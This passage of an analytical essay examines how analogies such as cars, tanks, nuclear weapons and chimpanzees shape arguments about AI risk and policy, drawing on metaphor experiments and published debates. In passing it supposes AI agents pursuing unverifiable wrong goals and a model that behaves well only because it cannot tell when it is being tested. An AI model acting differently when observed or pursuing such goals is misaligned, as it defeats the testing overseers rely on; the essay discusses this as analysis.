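| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphors | 485 | 74% | 56% | 18 points |
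| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% | 17 points |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | 697 | 53% | 55% | −2 points |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, reclassified | 876 | 34% | 30% | 4 points |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% | 8 points |

(The row for Steen and colleagues counts people's first choices and leaves out those who read "problem".)

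Even the last difference is uncertain, since with 521 people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 16 points. Steen's failure to find an effect is also weak evidence against a small one. About 350 people read each metaphor in the largest experiment, and an experiment of that size would detect a true difference of 5 points only about a quarter of the time.

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and reported reproducing the effect. But they left out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally, and checked for a difference in only one direction. When they counted the mixed answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

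Metaphors seem more likely to shift opinion by a few percentage points than by 18. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor mattered more than whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. But in their 2015 experiment with two policies, the gap between the parties was 22 points, nearly three times the gap between the metaphors.

### Did analogies help to cause the Vietnam War?

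Unlike these participants, officials have advisers, secret reports and weeks to think. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials used analogies when they decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and to send large numbers of ground troops to the South. He drew on declassified records and interviews with former officials.

Khong argues that analogies helped officials decide what kind of problem they faced in Vietnam, how much was at stake, and how effective, moral and risky each option was likely to be. He thinks the Korean War was the most influential analogy. It suggested that American troops could save a southern state from a communist northern one, but that China might join the war if the Americans went too far, as it had in 1950. According to Khong, this helps explain why President Johnson rejected both withdrawal and much heavier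 attacks on North Vietnam. The Munich analogy gave Johnson a reason to fight but little guidance on how to do it.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, preferred to compare the war in Vietnam with France's defeat there in 1954. He also listed ways in which South Vietnam differed from South Korea, such as its lack of a stable government, but President Johnson still escalated the war.

Politicians also use analogies to sell decisions they have made for other reasons. Khong replies that officials used the same analogies in secret meetings, where they had no public to persuade. This only partly answers the objection, because officials also have to persuade each other. His better argument is that the Korea analogy explains which option Johnson chose as well as his willingness to fight. A general wish to contain communism would have been compatible with several of the options.

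China's behaviour in 1950 was direct evidence of how it might behave in 1965, so a president who saw no other resemblance between the Korean and Vietnam wars could still have held back for fear of China. Khong makes a good case that analogies narrowed the options, but we can't test what would have been decided in 1965 without the Korean analogy.

### From invention to law

Matthijs Maas collected 55 ways of describing AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of how metaphors affect policy. His list includes tools, weapons, nuclear weapons and the internal combustion engine, but neither cars nor tanks. He argues that metaphors matter at five stages:

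1. Inventing the technology. In the early 2000s, calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped to keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors dropped its own model.
2. Studying its effects. The comparison between software code and legal texts encouraged lawyers to study what code does to society.
3. Deciding which problems deserve attention. Campaigners against landmines and blinding lasers succeeded partly by stressing the horrific injuries, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
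4. Making policy. Officials who think of AI as a product may turn to product-safety law, which can miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model.
5. Writing and applying the law. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. A court that likens a chatbot to a search engine might extend this protection to it, while a court that treats the chatbot as the author of its answers might not.

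The evidence is strongest for courts, because judges have to say which earlier cases a new one resembles, and they publish their reasons. Lawyers therefore argue openly over which comparison to use. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* describes lawsuits over AI image generators in which one side calls the programs collage tools, which suggests copying, and the other likens them to art inspectors who study pictures closely, which suggests learning. Maas notes that lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, soldiers, animals and child soldiers. The choice matters legally because an army may buy weapons but may not recruit children.

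At the earlier stages, it is harder to separate the metaphor's effect from that of other events. The American military called the internet a "domain" of conflict, like land or sea, and later set up a Cyber Command. It might have done so whatever it called the internet, once other countries began breaking into its networks. For the policymaking stage, Maas cites the 2011 crime experiments, but notes that most people favoured enforcement whichever metaphor they read. The later experiments are another reason for caution.

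### How to test the car, the tank and the bomb

None of the experiments described here is about AI, so applying their results to AI is itself an argument by analogy. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving four groups articles about an AI model that were identical except for the opening sentence. One version would make no comparison, and the other three would compare the model to a self-driving car, a tank or a nuclear weapon. Participants would then rate the danger and how strongly they supported safety standards, government command of military AI, and a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models.

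Asking people about all three policies would help show how a comparison affects their judgment. If people carry the relations in a comparison over to AI, comparing it to a car should mainly raise support for standards, to a tank for government command, and to a nuclear weapon for the ban. If the phrase "nuclear weapon" simply frightens people, it should raise support for all three policies.

The group without a comparison is essential, because Steen's participants moved towards enforcement just from reading about crime. An alarming article about AI could likewise increase support for regulation whether or not it included an analogy. Even this group would not be a perfect control. Thibodeau and Boroditsky object that replacing "beast" with "problem" also makes a text less vivid, and removing a comparison with nuclear weapons would do the same.

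The test would also need roughly 1,600 people in each of four groups, or 6,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support for a policy that about half of people favor. About 110 people per group would have been enough to detect the 18-point effect found in 2011.

### Are experts immune, and does the effect last?

Gilovich's other two experiments suggest that comparisons can sway even experts judging their own subject. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented college players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional who played in the same position. However, there were only 32 participants, and they had little to go on apart from the description. A coach who had watched a player for a season might have ignored the comparison.

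Experts may also rely on analogies more than other people do, because they know more cases. The former defence secretary Ashton Carter called historical reasoning "the dominant mental methodology of real policymakers", according to The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025). But someone who knows the familiar case well may still know little about the new one. A general who understands tanks can correct a false claim about them, but may not notice an important difference between a tank and a language model.

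The experiments show little about how long any effect lasts. In the crime studies, people answered within minutes of reading the text, and nobody questioned them again weeks later. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that a metaphor's influence could grow if it leads people to look for information that confirms it. That is possible, but their participants only chose a topic to investigate and never received the information. In public debate, unlike in the experiments, people hear the same comparisons many times, along with rival ones. Years of hearing that AI is like a nuclear weapon might change opinions more than one sentence does, or the effect might cancel out if people hear just as often that it is like a car.

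## Should arguments about AI risk do without analogies?

A comparison that can shift opinions, even slightly, should provide some evidence. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) argued that most comparisons in the debate about AI risk provide almost none. Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, listed ten examples, including comparisons of AI to an octopus, a superior alien species, an engineered virus and, in a remark by Hinton, nuclear weapons.

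Barnett objects that speakers choose a comparison for the image it evokes, when a less frightening one might fit equally well. He also objects that listeners then treat the image as a model of how AI works, and form detailed beliefs without being given any reason for them. He doesn't mind analogies that only explain an idea, but he thinks arguments about what AI will do should rest on direct claims about AI, and that anyone who wants a base rate should look for all the relevant past cases.

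### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Barnett's main example comes from Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk. On a podcast, she compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is a good illustration if she only meant that a friendly AI could conceivably turn out dangerous, but it is no better than the dog as evidence that one probably will.

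Analogies with bombs and cars can support opposite conclusions about releasing a large model's weights. Hinton said that releasing them is like selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack. Someone who favours open weights could reply that it is like selling cars at a dealership, since cars kill people too and most of us are glad that anyone can buy one. Neither analogy describes what someone could do with the weights, so neither gives a reason to choose it over the other.

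Swapping the source is still useful, because it makes people ask why the two sources turn out differently. Golden retrievers are gentle largely because breeders watched how dogs behaved around people and kept choosing the gentle ones. Developers also select for good behaviour when they train a model. Experiments on models can help to show whether a model's behaviour in training predicts its later behaviour as well as a dog's does. Comparing the car with the bomb raises the questions of how many people one buyer could harm and whether anyone could stop him in time.

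### Can anyone argue about AI without comparisons?

David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, replied in the comments that Barnett offered no real alternative to analogies, because the AI systems that worry people most do not exist yet and nobody can inspect them. Barnett expected AI to take up roles in society gradually while people keep shaping it, and he called this a "straightforward extrapolation" of the trends of 2024. Manheim objected that this rests on a comparison too, since "straightforward" suggests moving in a straight line, and that Barnett had not shown that AI will develop that way.

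Manheim is right that every forecast assumes the future will resemble the past in some respect, but some are easier to check than others. Patel's expectation that the price of a given level of AI ability will fall tenfold a year could prove wrong within twelve months. The claim that AI is like a chimpanzee has no date by which it should come true. Barnett's picture of AI fitting into society is somewhere in between, because he gave few numbers.

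Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought that most people need something concrete, and proposed pairing analogies. A writer would give one comparison, then a plausible rival, and explain which is better or where AI lies between them. A third reader added that analogies help people quickly find where they disagree. For example, someone who thinks a model is more like a self-driving car than a nuclear weapon might have to say why, perhaps because its developer can withdraw it, and an opponent could then dispute that. One weakness of pairing is that AI may not lie anywhere between the two.

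Barnett's later work suggests that comparisons are hard to give up. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for arguing through parables and analogies. One of these likens training an AI to evolution, which gave humans desires that would have been hard to predict, such as a taste for ice cream. Barnett and his co-authors reply with a direct claim about how the two processes work. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, adjusts every number in the network itself, so it should give developers much closer control over the result.

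Their "more accurate analogy" is a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest and comes to condemn it too. They also compare AI with genetically enhanced humans and with Microsoft. The comparison with the child makes their argument easier to follow, but the argument depends on the claim about gradient descent, and a reader who doubted that claim would have no reason to accept the comparison.

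*The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* is closer to what Barnett asked for. It argues that companies will build AI agents that pursue goals, that nobody can easily verify those goals, that methods for controlling the agents will become less reliable as they grow more capable, and that even slightly wrong goals could then be catastrophic. Readers can dispute each claim without comparing AI to a bomb. The argument does use a metaphor when it says that developers "grow" AI systems instead of specifying them, but a description of training could replace it without changing the argument. "Like nuclear weapons at Radio Shack" is harder to replace, because very little of the argument is left without it.

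### When does a difference count?

A few months of debate did not turn Manheim into a defender of every comparison. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, Manheim argues that AI differs from dangerous germs in three important ways:

- **What they can attack.** Germs attack bodies, which change little and which scientists understand increasingly well. AI could do harm through computers, markets, infrastructure and politics as well.
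- **How people defend themselves.** Health services have long experience of epidemics, whereas defences against AI are mostly theoretical.
- **What the rules require.** Doctors and laboratories know which diseases to report and to whom. Manheim found no such rules for AI, although California has required large developers to report serious safety incidents since January 2026.

A reader named Steve replied that it makes no sense to ask whether the differences outweigh the similarities in general. He and Manheim are very similar in how their hearts work, but probably less similar in which films they like. He gave an example of an argument that Manheim's list does not affect. Governments spent too little on preventing pandemics even after COVID-19, so they might also do too little after a first AI disaster. This argument is about how governments behave after a shock, so the fact that AI can attack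 more things than a virus can does not weaken it.

This is Bartha's rule about critical disanalogies, applied to one inference at a time. Manheim answered that people seldom take such care, and many simply say AI needs the same regulation as germs. He accepted narrower uses, such as citing COVID-19 to show the benefit of acting early against something that grows exponentially. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how careless readers will use a comparison.

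*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) recommends the more helpful wording "This aspect of AI is like X", and shows how such a narrow comparison can lead to a test. If AI models learn as people do, for example, they should learn better when easy material comes first. The essay reports no convincing demonstration of this, though choosing better material does seem to help. A test like this is useful even when the comparison fails, because it shows where the resemblance stops.

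### Which past cases does AI belong with?

Replacing an analogy with a base rate still requires choosing a comparison, because a base rate depends on a reference class. Every case belongs to many classes, which can give different frequencies. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, a 50-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to two groups with different death rates. An insurer can find out which grouping works best by checking its predictions against thousands of customers, but nobody can do this for AI as a whole, because there is only one case.

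Suppose that we want to know the chance that a technology will ever kill more than 10,000 people in a single day. AI could belong to at least three classes:

- Consumer products, such as cars and telephones, have not done this.
- Some weapons have. American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and the atomic bombs followed in August.
- General-purpose technologies, such as the computer and the internal combustion engine, have not done it by accident. But the bombers over Tokyo had engines, so the answer depends on whether we count weapons that the technology made possible.

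Now suppose that two people agree on a base rate for each class: 1 percent for consumer products, 10 percent for general-purpose technologies and 50 percent for weapons. (These figures are invented.) One of them thinks AI is mostly like a consumer product, and gives the three classes weights of 80, 15 and 5 percent:

0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.8%

The other thinks it is mostly like a weapon, and gives them weights of 10, 30 and 60 percent:

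0.10 × 1% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.60 × 50% = 33.1%

They agree about every past case, but one thinks the disaster is seven times as likely as the other does. Their weights depend on how similar each thinks AI is to the members of each class, so both are still using analogies. More historical research would improve the base rates, but to settle the weights they would have to discuss what AI can do and who will have it.

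Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also doubt such calculations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that a sound probability estimate needs either a class of similar events, such as the car accidents an insurer has data on, or a precise model, such as the rules of poker. They think neither exists for AI risk.

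### Normal, or different in kind?

Their own essay nevertheless relies on comparisons with past technologies. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal, so it can still transform society. They expect the transformation to take decades because people and companies have to change how they work. Electricity did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

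They can consistently use this history while rejecting a base rate for catastrophe, because earlier technologies may be a good guide to how fast companies reorganise but not to the worst thing AI could do. They are also selective about nuclear history. They prefer to compare accidents with civilian AI to nuclear power, which never caused an arms race, partly because reactor accidents mainly hurt the country that has them. The comparison is less convincing for a model that people use in a hundred countries at once. They leave out military AI altogether, so they do not answer the tank argument.

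Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI. Their example was a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, not the most cautious. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals having decided whether to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure adoption by hours of use. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown a lot since then. Hours are still the better measure of economic change, but the number of bold users matters more for risk.

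The two sides also disagree about what self-driving cars show. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Driving software improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely let unfinished cars practise everywhere. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so an AI that learned as efficiently would not need decades. This comparison leaves out the some sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving that teenagers have before they drive. But it does show that not every AI system would need as long as the cars did.

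*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects to comparing AI with electricity because earlier inventions gave people better tools to carry out their ideas, whereas AI can do some of the thinking itself. The essay also argues that if past continuity proved future continuity, no change could ever be bigger than those before it. This is correct, but it shows only that an unprecedented change is possible. Whether one is likely depends on evidence about AI, such as how much each round of AI research speeds up the next (k in the chain-reaction model).

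Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified what their comparison covers. The journalist Derek Thompson (not the Ben Thompson who wrote about Anthropic) accepted their view of the economy but not of the dangers. In reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) says that their argument about misuse was always separate, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. Electricity's 40 years are therefore evidence about productivity, not about break-ins. They argue that restrictions to prevent misuse would gain only a few months, since open models are not far behind the best closed ones, and that governments should use that time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets.

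### An answer that works against everything

*But AI is Different*, an anonymous 2026 post, argues that people who fear AI can dismiss any precedent, because the future system is so loosely specified that they can suppose whatever difference their argument requires. If someone says that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, they answer that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any human population. If someone says that neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly pursue one goal, they answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to do so. According to the post, this is why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1 percent or at 50 percent.

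The complaint is fair when someone says only that "AI is different", but not when they name a difference that others can check. Anyone can confirm today that copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the comparison with stolen uranium fails. The claim that "a superintelligence would find a way around it" can't be checked like that. Some precedents are also weak regardless of how AI differs from earlier cases. The history of coerced populations, for example, is poor reassurance because enslaved people in Haiti overthrew their rulers and founded a state in 1804.

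The post also argues that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented technology should be even less reliable. An AI agent called Luci replied in the comments that this counts equally against confident claims that AI is the same as earlier technologies. Luci concluded that people should be very uncertain, and therefore cautious. The uncertainty follows, but acting cautiously requires knowing which policy is the cautious one. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI to a few companies would be dangerous, because many systems would share the same weaknesses.

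"AI is normal" can become just as hard to refute. As Derek Thompson summarises the view, it is normal for new technologies to cause financial bubbles, monopolies, job losses and early chaos over safety. Narayanan, quoted by the publisher O'Reilly, says he would not expect even recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual patterns. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks how "normal" can describe AI systems to which chief executives could hand over most of their big decisions, a future Narayanan seems to foresee.

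He and Kapoor do make some predictions that could fail, including that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* says that both predictions are already failing. For forecasting, it cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, but matching them would not refute the prediction that AI won't clearly beat them. For persuasion, it cites a study in which GPT-4 often won debates against people, but changing your mind in a debate doesn't require acting against your own interests. Both predictions remain useful because each side can say what result would prove it wrong.

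### Five steps for testing a comparison

These disputes suggest a procedure for anyone who meets an argument of the form "AI is like X":

1. Name the conclusion, precisely enough that it could be false.
2. Name the mechanism that produced the outcome in the source.
3. Look for the same mechanism in the target.
4. Try a rival source that shares the obvious features but turned out differently.
5. State what observation would end the comparison.

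The second and third steps are Bartha's test, and the fourth draws on Barnett's golden retriever analogy. The fifth addresses the complaint about "AI is different", and applies equally to people who find a comparison reassuring. The procedure can show which facts about AI the argument needs, though it can't prove a conclusion.

### "Release AI gradually, as with self-driving cars"

Barnett and colleagues argue that developers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing successive versions and fixing whatever went wrong. They say OpenAI made its language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way. Developers of self-driving cars have followed this approach most carefully.

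"Gradually" could mean that models improve slowly over the years, or that each model reaches only a few users at first. Waymo is gradual in the second sense, since it opens one city at a time. A precise conclusion would be that if a company releases each model to a small group first, and adds users only while the model's record is good, it will find and fix dangerous faults before they do great harm.

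Gradual release is only part of how transport becomes safer. People also notice crashes, investigators can usually find the cause, and someone has the power to stop the vehicles. According to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board are one reason flying has become so safe. The driverless-car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence after safety failures. Without such pressure, learning can stall. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that AI in cars had been linked to at least 25 deaths in the United States, and that neither her 2016 warning to the Senate nor a driver's death weeks later had led the government to regulate it.

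Some AI failures fit this pattern. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had apparently not expected people to have. Users noticed at once, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. A small trial might have revealed the problem while exposing fewer users to it. Rarer faults require larger trials. If a fault affects one conversation in a million, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only a 1 percent chance of revealing it. A trial of 3 million would have a 95 percent chance, by the arithmetic that RAND used for miles.

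The larger trial would also produce three failures on average, compared with 1,000 a day if the company went straight to a billion conversations a day. The company could reasonably accept three invented legal citations, but not three workable recipes for a pandemic.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices the failure. The Philadelphia police did not know about Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them months later. A criminal who gets a model to write malicious software won't report it, and may wait until the model is widely available before using the software. The mechanism is therefore much weaker for misuse than for mistakes. If a company publishes the weights, it can't release the model gradually, because the first users can pass it on to everyone else.

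Yudkowsky and Soares also say that developers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but those methods have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range of AI systems between those two levels. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not take over the world, and AI systems of similar power would give people time to correct problems. This answers the claim that there will be only one chance to learn, but the lessons might still stop working as AI gets stronger. For example, a fix might work only because a model can't tell when it is being tested, and fail on a stronger model that can.

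Social media is a good alternative to the self-driving car as an analogy for AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor raise it themselves. Social media feeds use AI to choose what people see, and like self-driving cars, they reached the public in stages and changed constantly in response to data. Yet researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds do, regulators have been slow, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendations. Unlike with a car, people could not trace a feed's failures to their cause. An AI system that reads X-rays is more like a car, because later tests can show that it missed a tumour, while a chatbot that slowly makes its users lonelier is more like a social media feed.

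A disaster during a small trial would certainly show that the comparison with Waymo fails, but it would come too late, so a company needs to watch for earlier evidence. Two earlier signs would be that outsiders keep finding serious faults after the company has widened access, and that fixes from one model keep failing on the next. A company could commit in advance to stop expanding access if it saw either. A company that won't name any result that would make it stop is releasing its models in stages but not learning from them as Waymo does.
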